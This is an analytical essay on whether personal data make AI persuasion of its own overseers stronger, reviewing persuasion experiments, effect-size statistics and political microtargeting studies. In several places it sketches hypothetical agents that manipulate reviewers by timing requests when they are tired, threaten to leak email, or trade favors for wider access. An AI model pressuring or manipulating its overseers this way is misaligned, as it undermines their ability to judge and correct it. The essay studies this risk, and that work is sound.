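# How much does personal data amplify AI persuasion of its own overseers?

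## What the question means and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of text, speech or images from an AI system to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experiments in politics, marketing, public health, online shopping and charitable giving, and found that these systems have often matched human persuaders and sometimes beaten them.

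The people being persuaded in such experiments are usually voters, shoppers or paid survey participants. An AI system could also try to persuade the people who oversee it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that an AI might get humans to act for it well before it could act alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, mention that manipulative content could help AI systems escape oversight. A system that works alongside its overseers also tends to collect information about them. The question here is how much more persuasive that information makes the system than it would be with a message written for anyone.

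### Overseers and what a system may know about them

An overseer is a person whose role includes checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Examples include software engineers who review code from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) before the code goes into a product, evaluators who test a model before its release, and managers who decide how much access an agent gets. Ordinary users are also overseers when an agent asks to delete a folder or pay an invoice and they decide whether to approve it, which may take only two seconds.

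Personal data means any information about an individual that a persuader can use, whether the person supplied it, the system saved it from earlier interactions, or a model inferred it. An assistant may store past chats and notes on a user's preferences. With permission, it can read email and calendars, and at work it may have access to logs of who changed, approved or rejected what. Bengio and colleagues expect AI browsers, which have a built-in assistant, to give systems even more data.

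Overseers differ considerably in how much personal data a model has about them. It may have no data on a contractor who grades anonymous outputs. But if an engineer has worked with the same coding agent for a year, her review comments show which changes she reads line by line and which she approves with little scrutiny, and her calendar shows when she is in a hurry. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) warned that this kind of knowledge shows advertisers and political campaigns what drives people, where they are weak, when they are easiest to sway and how to pitch an appeal. In principle, the argument also applies to the office, but an experiment is needed to measure how large the advantage is in practice.

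### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Susser and colleagues also offer workable definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion. To persuade, in the strict sense, is to give someone reasons they can weigh for themselves. To manipulate is to steer someone's decision covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. To coerce is to narrow someone's options until only the coercer's choice makes sense. An agent persuades a reviewer if it lists the test results in favor of its code change, manipulates her if it holds the request back until she is tired and rushed, and coerces her if it threatens to leak her email.

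Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips commonly count as manipulation although the target can hardly miss them, which fits poorly with any definition that depends on concealment. An agent that resubmits the same rejected request eleven times would be another example of such open pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or behavior, and manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion.

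The dispute matters less for measurement than one might expect, because most experiments record a person's final opinion and not how they reached it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they record may come from honest argument, manipulative cues, or both. The same is true of the persuasive effect, the average difference in opinion or behavior between people who received a message and a control group who did not. The use of personal data does not settle which label fits either. If an assistant explains a database change to a designer by referring to the screens she works on, it is using data about her, but it is probably helping her judge the change.

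### Three comparisons, one of which answers the question

Researchers usually measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to groups so that, apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they read or whom they talk to. The meaning of the result depends on which two groups the researchers compare.

In an invented example, people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that AI agents should be allowed to install routine software updates without human review. Those who receive no message average 50, and those who read a human campaigner's message average 54. The average is 58 among those who read an AI system's generic message, written without data about the recipient, and 59 among those who read its personalized message, whose content or framing depends on such data.

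| Personalized AI message compared with | Averages | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 59 and 50 | 9 points | Everything the message does |
| A human persuader | 59 and 54 | 5 points | AI and data together, against a person |
| A generic message from the same AI | 59 and 58 | 1 point | What the data add |

Amplification is the extra effect of personal data as a share of the generic message's effect. If an AI moves opinion by 9 points with personal data and 8 points without it, the amplification is 1 divided by 8, or 12.5%. A headline could truthfully report the 9-point effect, or that it is more than twice a human campaigner's 4 points, but neither comparison measures the value of personal data, because the AI gets 8 of the 9 points without it.

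Researchers often confuse these comparisons. For example, Noels and colleagues cite as evidence for personalization an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, talked with believers in conspiracy theories about their particular beliefs and reduced those beliefs by about 21%. That figure is the effect of the whole conversation, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall came from the tailoring and how much from GPT-4's command of the facts.

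Comparisons with human persuaders mix in even more factors besides personal data. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople and highly skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. According to Tadepalli, the AI systems moved views about 5 points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. An AI differs from a canvasser in many ways besides what it knows about the listener, and the listener's beliefs about the speaker can also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. The effect is often reversed for one-way messages, where Noels and colleagues report that readers tend to find a text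 less persuasive when it is labeled as written by an AI. The best-known figure on personalized AI persuasion also comes from a comparison with humans. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported 81.2% higher odds of agreement for GPT-4 with personal data than for human opponents without it.

The control group in the study by Akbulut and colleagues read information cards, and the researchers had chosen cards that favored one side. The results therefore show the effect of chatting with an AI compared with one-sided reading, which is probably smaller than the effect compared with no message at all.

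To isolate the effect of personal data, a study must compare a personalized message with a generic one while keeping the model, goal, length and instructions the same. If the personalized version also comes with a stronger instruction to persuade, the measured effect of the data will include the effect of that instruction. In a conversation, even a chatbot that starts with no data learns about people from their replies. A trial that compares chatbots with and without a profile therefore measures what the profile adds to that learning, which may be less than it would add to a single message.

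Amplification also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the effect of the generic message. If personal data add 1 point to a generic effect of 2 points, the amplification is 50%, but if they add 1 point to an effect of 16, it is about 6%. When the generic effect is close to zero, the percentage means almost nothing, so it is best read alongside the difference in points. Amplification can also be negative if the tailoring is clumsy. Noels and colleagues argue that the useful question is how much the best method of personalization could raise persuasiveness, since a persuader with data can always ignore them. That is a fair point about what is possible in principle, but an experiment measures only the method that the researchers tried.

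### How to read the numbers

Researchers measure different outcomes. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes, such as a change in belief, attitude or behavior, from stand-ins, such as how persuasive people judge a message to be. People can judge a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. For an overseer, the outcome that matters is the decision to approve or refuse, and few experiments measure anything close to that. Akbulut and colleagues came closer by asking participants to commit real money after giving their opinion. Most studies also measure outcomes minutes after the message, and few follow up weeks later.

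A **percentage point** (pp) is one point on a scale from 0 to 100. A move from 50 to 59 is a rise of 9 pp, or 18% of the starting value. Some studies report the average rating and others the share of people who agree, and these can change by very different amounts. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points. Raising everyone's rating by 1 point then moves only about 16 people in every 1,000 across the midpoint, a change of 1.6 pp in the share who agree. If the midpoint were the line between refusing a request and approving it, those 16 would be the reviewers whose decision changed. Bengio and colleagues, in a table of representative experiments, list shifts of 9 to 12 pp in views on policy beside a 40 pp rise in the rate of errors, but these figures are hardly comparable even though they share a unit.

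**Odds ratios.** The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which 24.4% of people who read nothing agreed with the claim, against 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The odds of agreeing were 0.244/0.756, or 0.32, for those who read nothing and 0.435/0.565, or 0.77, for those who read the article. The odds ratio is about 2.4, which a paper could also report as "140% higher odds". The share who agreed rose by 19 pp, or by 78% in relative terms. These figures all describe the same result, but the odds version sounds the largest. The same odds ratio can also mean a much smaller change in percentage points. If only 5% agreed at the start, an odds ratio of 2.4 would mean a rise of only about 6 pp.

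**Confidence intervals.** Any experiment tests a sample of people, and a different sample would give a somewhat different answer. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Suppose the invented experiment has 1,000 people per group and the same spread of 25 points. The interval around the 9 pp total effect then runs from about 6.8 to 11.2, so there is little doubt that the message works. The interval around the 1 pp that the data add runs from about −1.2 to 3.2. Because that range includes zero as well as 3 pp, which would be an amplification of nearly 40%, the experiment has not shown whether the data help. For an odds ratio, "no difference" is 1 instead of zero.

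Papers often also report a P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, which generally corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes the value for no difference.

**Statistical power.** Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With a spread of 25 points, that takes about 120 people per group for an effect of 9 pp, about 1,100 for 3 pp and about 9,800 for 1 pp, because an effect one-ninth the size needs 81 times the sample. Asking people for their opinion before the message as well as after it reduces the number needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the figure for 1 pp falls to about 3,500. The disputed gains from personalization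 are small. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed, with some studies finding about 3 pp and others little or nothing. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that an AI system persuades people but far too small to show whether personal data helped it.

Small studies can also overstate an effect. With 100 people per group, the observed gain in the invented experiment would have to be about 7 pp to count as significant. If the true gain is 1 pp, any such study that finds a significant benefit from personal data overstates it about sevenfold. Significant results also tend to get published more easily than null ones.

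## Why personal data might help a persuader, and why the gain might be small

Experiments will often miss or exaggerate a gain of only a point or two from personal data, so it helps to know in advance how large a gain to expect. Psychologists have good reasons to think that a message persuades better when it fits its reader. But the gain from targeting may be small, because a persuader who already has a strong generic message gains only from the people who would have responded better to a different one.

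### Why a fitted message should persuade

The usual starting point is the elaboration likelihood model, which divides persuasion into two routes according to how much people think about a message. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, and any change of mind tends to be larger and last longer. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues, such as whether the source seems familiar or likable. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) suggests that personal details could help on both routes. A message about the reader's own work gives her a reason to think it through. It also feels familiar, which may lead her to trust the source.

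More thought can hurt the persuader, though, because a reader who pays closer attention also notices weak arguments. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, cite evidence that messages matched to the reader persuade only when their arguments are strong. A coding agent with a weak argument for skipping the tests might be more likely to persuade a reviewer who isn't paying close attention.

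Yazan and colleagues use a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues, who distinguish three ways to fit a message to a person: personalization, feedback and content matching. Suppose an agent wants a designer to approve a change to a database. Personalization, in Hawkins's narrow sense, signals that the message is meant for her. The agent might use her name, say that it wrote the explanation for her, or explain the change in terms of the screens she works on, which is called contextualization. Feedback tells her something about herself, for example that she approved the last nine changes of this type without edits. Content matching addresses whatever her decision depends on. If she turned down an earlier change because there was no backup, the agent describes the backup. The agent needs little more than her job title to contextualize the message, but doing so leaves the argument unchanged. Content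 matching can improve the argument itself, but the agent has to know why she refuses, which is harder to find out.

The largest body of evidence for matching concerns people's motives. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experiments covering 206,482 participants. The experiments matched messages to people's goals, values or needs, for example by stressing independence to readers from individualistic cultures. The average correlation between receiving a matched message and the attitude, intention or behavior measured was 0.20, while other kinds of tailoring usually average below 0.10. The correlation was 0.30 when the comparison message clashed with people's motives, but only 0.17 when it was generic.

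A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation, or nearly 9 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that entire messages from GPT-4 moved views on immigration and schools by only about 2.5 to 4 points, so the older figure is a poor guide to what data would add to an AI's political messages. Nearly two-thirds of the older experiments used students. The effects were also larger where researchers had induced a motive than where they had measured one that people already had, and a persuader with a file on someone would be working with existing motives. All the older experiments date from before 2019, so a current language model may write a better generic message than the ones they used. Results also varied so widely that a new matched message could plausibly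 do worse than the message it is compared with.

Argyle and colleagues tested the theory directly. GPT-4 sent some people a generic message, sent others a message tailored to their demographics and politics, and held six-turn conversations with a further group to make them think harder. The researchers predicted that tailored messages would persuade more than generic ones, and that conversations would persuade more than either. Two experiments, each with more than 1,800 people and large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, did not clearly confirm either prediction. They do not rule out a smaller gain, or gains from data that the researchers did not collect.

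### Which data are worth having

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to demographic data. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two leading proponents of psychological matching, replied that researchers should expect a null result from "simple sociodemographics", as opposed to "rich psychological characteristics" such as personality or moral values. If someone's age means little to her, an appeal to people of her age gives her no new reason to agree.

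Teeny and Matz's *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) sets out a framework that, as Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes it, sorts studies by how the persuader gathers personal information, what type it is, how the persuader turns it into a message, and how the message reaches the person. Personal data can be too coarse. In Teeny's example, a science-fiction fan who hates dragons and elves gets an advert for a fantasy film. Chat histories could supply the missing detail, since people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant.

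Some experiments support the proponents. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to psychological profiles had more influence than non-personalized ones, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. Hackenburg and Margetts point out in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their own experiment measured attitude change directly and used a large sample, unlike several of the studies their critics cite. They also call the claim about demographics puzzling, because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns actually have these data. But they agree that richer data might work better and that GPT-4 tailored its messages only slightly.

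I would separate two things that personal data can predict: a person's opinion, and which of two messages would change it more.

 

To tailor a message, a persuader needs to know which argument would move someone. Party membership may show that she opposes immigration without showing which argument would change her mind. Personality scores are likewise useful for tailoring only if they help predict which arguments work on a person. In their second study, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write adverts for smartwatches and flu vaccines in versions for people high or low in a trait. In nearly all comparisons, the two groups differed by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations in how much they preferred the high-trait version. The difference is real, but at that size the personality group accounted for no more than about 5% of the variation in preferences, some of which is noise. An overseer's assistant may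 have a record of which explanations she accepted in the past, which could be more useful evidence than a personality score.

### How much targeting can gain

Salvi and colleagues note that microtargeting relies on effect heterogeneity, the extent to which the same message affects people differently, and that researchers dispute how much of it there is. A case with two messages shows why this matters. Suppose message A beats message B by d percentage points on average. The difference between their effects varies from person to person, following a bell curve with standard deviation s. Without data, the persuader sends A to everyone. With perfect data, the persuader sends B to the people who respond better to B. The average gain over always sending A is

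gain = s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Φ(−d/s) is therefore the share of people who respond better to B. The gain is B's advantage averaged over the whole group, counting zero for anyone who responds better to A.

If s is 1 point and the messages are equally good on average (d = 0), the second term is zero and the gain is φ(0), or 0.40 points. If A is instead 1 point better on average (d = 1), the gain is 0.242 − 0.159, or 0.08 points. About 16 people in 100 then respond better to B, by about half a point on average, and the other 84 would have received A anyway. If A alone moves opinion by 8 points, the amplification is 5% when d = 0 and 1% when d = 1.

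The size of s depends on the correlation between the two messages' effects. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (2024) proves that the gain rises with the variation in each message's effect and falls with this correlation. If each effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, s is 3 when the correlation is 0.5 but only 1.3 when it is 0.9. Tailoring can therefore gain little even when people differ greatly in how persuadable they are, because both messages persuade the same people. Knowing who those people are would still help an agent that can choose which reviewer to ask.

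Differences in how people respond to messages can even be useless for choosing which one to send. If message A beats message B by half a point for some people and by 3 points for others, the best policy is still to send everyone A. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary* (2022) makes the same point about medical treatments.

Real data also predict only part of the difference. Let r be the correlation between the predicted and the true difference. If the predictions are unbiased and also follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is r·s, which replaces s in the formula.

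| Correlation r | s = 1, d = 0 | s = 1, d = 1 | s = 3, d = 0 | s = 3, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Weak prediction reduces the gain from personal data most when one message is more popular on average, because the persuader rarely has enough evidence to choose the other. Such differences in popularity are common. Xu and colleagues found that people preferred an advert for a music festival in an extraverted style by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, regardless of their own personality. With d/s at 0.7, even perfect prediction gains only a little over a third of what it would gain if the two adverts were equally popular.

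Dropping the bell-curve assumption does not change the result much. *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning* (2023) derives an upper bound on the gain for any distribution. Here the bound is (√(V + d²) − d)/2, where V is the part of the variance in the difference that the data explain. With V = 1, the bound is 0.5 points at d = 0 and 0.21 points at d = 1.

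### A model can write outside the menu

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing between A and B, so it is in effect choosing from a very large set of messages. Suppose all the messages are equally good on average, the difference in effect between any two has s = 1, and the model predicts every response perfectly. The gain over sending everyone the same message is then 0.40 points with two messages, 1.1 with ten and 1.8 with a hundred. If the correlation between predicted and true effects is 0.3, the gains are 0.12, 0.33 and 0.53 points. A new message can also include an argument that matters to just one person and that nobody would put in a generic text. For both reasons, a model could gain more than the formula for two messages gives.

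A wider choice of arguments only helps if the model uses it. Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of GPT-4's arguments and found that the content of the generic and tailored messages overlapped strongly. This overlap made the study a clean test of presentation, but it also means that the personal data barely changed the arguments. Better prompting may not be enough to change that. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment that, as well as prompting, tried further training and a scoring model to pick the most persuasive message for each person, and the effect of personalization was still comparatively small. It is probably also harder to predict how someone will respond to a message that nobody has read before.

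### How tailoring can backfire

Most research on matching reports a benefit, but Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, also discuss cases where it made messages less persuasive. One obvious cause is a wrong profile. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed 1,101 Americans one of three adverts for a fictional nonprofit that worked on crime and relations with the police. One advert appealed openly to liberals, one to conservatives and one to neither. By their estimate, moderate liberals rated the organization 0.07 standard deviations higher after the liberal advert than after the neutral one, but 1.05 lower after the conservative one. On those figures, a persuader choosing between the two partisan adverts for moderate liberals would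 have to choose correctly about 94% of the time just to do as well as the neutral advert. Among people in the political middle, both partisan adverts did worse than the neutral one.

These adverts stated their political side outright, so a subtler mistake, such as a wrong detail in a donation appeal, may do much less harm. A persuader that can gauge how uncertain its profile is can also use the neutral message instead, but it then loses the gain from personalizing.

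People may also resist when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. According to Kellogg Insight, heavy personalization can feel invasive or creepy. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a set of meta-analyses covering 28 articles, found that language that threatens people's freedom increases reactance, the urge to push back against pressure (r = 0.20). But pushy wording is different from using personal data, and a reader can know about the data without pushing back. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to political ads tailored to personality, and the tailored ads kept a persuasive advantage.

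Personal material can also weaken an argument. Yazan and colleagues had an assistant give everyone the same arguments against an expert recommendation, but for some participants it added analogies from their work or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, the analogies reduced its effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. They may have diluted the arguments, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything relevant to the decision. The assistant also announced that it was drawing on the person's background, which may have revealed an intent to persuade. The researchers tested neither explanation, and length can't fully explain the drop, because the analogies added as many words when the tone was warm and didn't reduce the assistant's effect.

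In a message of fixed length, tailoring can leave no room for the argument. In their first study, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a short smartwatch advert aimed at people open to new experiences. It wrote about "a timepiece of art" and said little about what the watch does, while the version for traditional people listed health data, calls and payments. Matching the advert to the reader's trait worked for only one of four combinations of product and trait. In the second study, the prompts required both versions to cover the same core features, and matching worked for nearly all the combinations. But participants compared the tailored adverts with each other, so the improvement does not show that either version would beat a good generic advert.

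### Finding a proposal that suits the person

Personal data could also help a persuader decide what to propose. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is really in their interests and show them the evidence. His main example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades, moved senators to committees they valued more, and gained influence in return, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI system could track what far more people want and find far more such deals. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that this bound is probably well above human level for a system that is intelligent enough. The deals could still be dangerous, because each person may benefit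 from their own deal but prefer that the AI not become so powerful.

Personal data might help much more here, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent wants more access and can make ten different offers in return, each of which a random tenth of engineers would accept, independently of the others. Sending everyone the same offer succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that knows what each engineer wants can find an acceptable offer for about 65% of them, an amplification of 550%. However, an agent with no data could send everyone the full list and let them choose. Personal data matter most when the list would be too long, when people would not think to ask for what they want, or when a deal depends on what somebody else wants, as Johnson's trades did.

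Message experiments hardly test any of this. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 a position to argue for, and Yazan and colleagues also fixed the arguments. Neither system could offer a compromise or anything in return. Such experiments measure what data add to the presentation of a fixed proposal, so they might show no gain even if Binder were right about the value of choosing the proposal.

Binder may still be wrong, because his case rests on a historical example and an argument, and he does not measure how much the data contribute. Johnson had seats to give out, but an AI agent may have little that its overseers want. If no proposal benefits both sides, the lower bound on persuasion is zero. An overseer's personal interests can also differ from the interests she is supposed to protect. If an agent offers to take over an engineer's night alerts in exchange for wider access, she may gain from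 the deal, but the offer is not evidence that the access is safe. An experiment to measure this kind of persuasion would have to let the AI choose its proposals with and without data about the person, and record how often people accept and what the AI gets in return.

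## Survey experiments on targeted messages written by people

Before language models, a persuader with personal data could rarely write a new message for every reader and usually had to choose from a fixed set. Researchers have measured how much choosing by personal data adds to persuasion, mostly with political ads. They show different ads to a large sample, record which ad works best on which kind of person, and use the results to pick ads for other people. These experiments isolate the effect of personal data fairly well because no AI writes the messages and everyone sees an ad from the same set, so the targeted group can't do better just because someone wrote better ads for it.

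### A 70% advantage for targeted ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues ran the most cited of these experiments, reported in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). In 2022 they tested ads supporting the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and ads opposing a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

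*Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News, 2023) describes the first study, which had two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy, as a control group, or watched one of many video ads about it. The researchers trained a machine learning model on their answers to predict, from a person's characteristics, which ad would persuade them most. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups. One was again a control group. The others saw the ad that had done best overall in the first phase, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model picked for them.

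Because the experiment included both of these rival strategies, the researchers could separate the value of testing ads from the value of knowing the audience. The gap between the random ad and the best ad is the value of testing, since a campaign can find its best ad and send it to everyone without personal data. The gap between the best ad and the targeted ad is what personal data add. A campaign that compares its targeted ads only with random ones will credit the data with both gains.

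Targeting by a single trait, such as party affiliation, was on average about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad, but the benefit varied a lot between the two policies, immigration and basic income. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarized the study, reports that the targeted immigration ads were more than twice as persuasive as the single best ad. The relative gain on basic income was therefore much smaller, and two policies are too few to show which result is more typical.

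The estimate is probably also imprecise. If the researchers split 5,000 people evenly among the four groups and ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 points. A 70% gain on an ad that moves opinion by 2 points is only 1.4 points. Adjusting for what people thought beforehand would help, but a study of this size can't measure such a small gain very precisely.

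### What 70% is worth in points

The ads behind such a ratio may have very little effect. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports experiments with ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, one ad moved ratings of a candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Making that effect 70% larger would add 0.9 points. The ads also moved the share of people who intended to vote for a candidate by 0.7 pp. A 70% increase would add 0.5 pp, or one extra vote for every 200 people who see the ad.

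How much targeting would help a stronger persuader depends on whether it adds the same percentage or the same number of points. Suppose targeting adds 1.4 points to an ad with a 2-point effect, an increase of 70%. If an AI's generic message has an 8-point effect, the same percentage would add 5.6 points, but the same 1.4 points would increase the effect by only 17.5%.

In the previous section's formula, the gain from targeting depends on how much the difference between two messages varies from person to person (s) and on how much better one is on average (d). If a stronger persuader multiplies everyone's response by four, s and d also quadruple, so the gain does too and the ratio stays at 70%. If the stronger persuader instead adds 6 points to everyone's response to every message, s and d don't change, and the gain stays at 1.4 points. Better facts might work in the second way, since they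 could help with every reader. Tappin's experiment had no stronger persuader to test this, so it would be a mistake to apply the 70% directly to the effects of current AI systems.

### Why one trait did as well as four

The model chose each person's ad using between one and four characteristics, from a list that included ideology, age and moral values. Tappin and colleagues found no further benefit from using more than one. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works", by which he meant using many traits at once.

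A shortage of test data could make further data about a person look worthless even if they are useful. Suppose each policy had ten ads and a control group, with about 1,050 people in each. Splitting them by party into Democrats, Republicans and independents leaves about 350 people per ad in each category. Splitting them by four traits with three levels each leaves about 13 per ad in each combination. If responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the typical error in an ad's estimated effect is about 2 points for the single trait and 10 points for the four together. With errors of 10 points, a campaign can't choose reliably between ads whose effects differ by a point or two.

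Machine learning reduces this problem by assuming that similar people respond similarly, so it doesn't have to estimate each small group's response separately. It still needs enough data to tell a real pattern from chance. The comparison of one trait with four also uses only the targeted group, so it is less precise than the main comparison.

Rand points out that targeting is easier for online shops than for campaigns, because a shop learns who bought its product and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely finds out whose mind it changed. An AI agent is more like the shop, because it usually learns whether an overseer approved its request. But one overseer may make only a few hundred such decisions, in many different situations, so the agent can't learn as much about her as a shop learns from thousands of customers.

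Extra traits did help in one study outside politics. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* used a statistical model to choose messages that would lead people to buy more efficient light bulbs. With the twenty most informative traits, the model estimated an average energy intensity (lower is better) of 1.84 for targeted messages, compared with 1.88 for the best single message. With ten traits, the estimates were 1.86 and 1.87. An improvement of 0.01 corresponds to a fall of more than 0.5% in energy consumption, so the difference between ten and twenty traits would matter to an energy agency. But these are a model's estimates of what targeting would achieve, and they may be too optimistic if the same data were used both to choose the messages and to score them.

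### Choosing the issue

In their second study, Tappin and colleagues used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person. According to Gilbert + Tobin, they showed people professionally made videos on issues where earlier survey data suggested those people were easiest to persuade. All the videos were meant to move people's views to the left.

Targeting clearly beat sending out ads without any testing, but it did slightly worse than sending everyone a single ad that had tested well. Gilbert + Tobin interpret the study as an attempt to change people's underlying belief systems, which makes the weak result seem to show that deep beliefs are hard to change. But the passage the firm quotes from the paper is more narrowly about the value of "targeting different issue attitudes for different people".

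A likely reason for the weak result is that some ads are better than others for nearly everyone, which makes d large compared with s. Similarly, according to a summary of a study of climate messages on the LSE Impact Blog (2025), campaigns can raise support for climate action with broad appeals that most people like, and don't need to hide or stress different parts of the message for different audiences.

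Binder's idea is to find a proposal that suits the person. Choosing an issue for each person is a little closer to that than choosing an ad, but the videos didn't offer anyone anything in return.

### How much the effects of ads vary

In an unusually large study, Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments on 49 ads with 34,000 people to look for differences in how people respond to ads. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, who watched either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad. All the experiments had the same design, so any differences in results would come from the ads, the audience or the moment in the campaign.

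The true effects varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 on the five-point scale (about 1.8 points out of 100) and 2 pp for voting intention. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of ads "does not vary greatly from person to person", and they advise campaigns to think carefully before paying for targeting.

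That finding is compatible with a 70% advantage, because even small differences between people can be large compared with a tiny average effect. Coppock and colleagues also estimated effects separately by party and by whether people lived in a battleground state. For ratings of candidates, the standard deviation of these subgroup effects was 0.15 on the five-point scale, or 3.75 points out of 100, about three times the average effect. A test rejected the hypothesis that the subgroup effects were all equal (P = 0.0002).

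The formula gives a rough estimate of how much targeting could gain from this variation. Part of the 3.75 points comes from ads that work better on everybody, which a campaign could find without personal data. Without that part, the standard deviation is about 3.3 points. If a group's response to one ad doesn't predict its response to another, s is about 4.7, and choosing the better ad for each group gains 1.9 points when the two ads are equally good on average. The amplification would be over 150%, although nobody's rating would change by much.

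This calculation favors targeting because it assumes that the campaign knows every group's true response and that the ads all have the same goal, when in fact they promoted or attacked different candidates. For voting intention, the same calculation gives no gain from targeting. The standard deviation was 2 percentage points both across subgroups and across whole experiments, and the test found no sign of differences between subgroups (P = 0.96). The published figures are rounded, so the true gain could be slightly above zero. Targeting might therefore help a persuader noticeably in improving someone's opinion but hardly at all in changing their decision.

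Some of the variation also doesn't help a campaign choose a message. Ads on the Democratic side moved Democrats by about 2.7 points, while ads on the Republican side had no clear effect on them. Both moved Republicans by about 1 point. A Democratic campaign could use this to decide whom to reach, but not what to show them, because it would never run the other side's ads.

The study also doesn't show whether richer data would help. Coppock and colleagues spent their budget on many short surveys, so they didn't measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, the kind of traits Teeny and Matz consider most promising. They also measured the effect of one more ad on people who had already seen many, at the height of a presidential campaign. An overseer deciding on an unfamiliar request has usually heard far less about the request.

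Two larger collections of tests by real campaigns support the view that choosing a good ad matters more than choosing one for each person. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments with 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents, and found small but meaningful differences between ads. In a talk titled *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, Tappin (2024) described an ongoing analysis of hundreds of experiments on ads that American campaigns had paid for. He and his coauthors estimated how the effects differed between subgroups, then simulated what a campaign could gain from those differences. The simulated gain was small, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently work. This result deserves more weight than the 70% figure as a guide to political advertising, since it comes from the same lead author and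 covers many more ads and issues.

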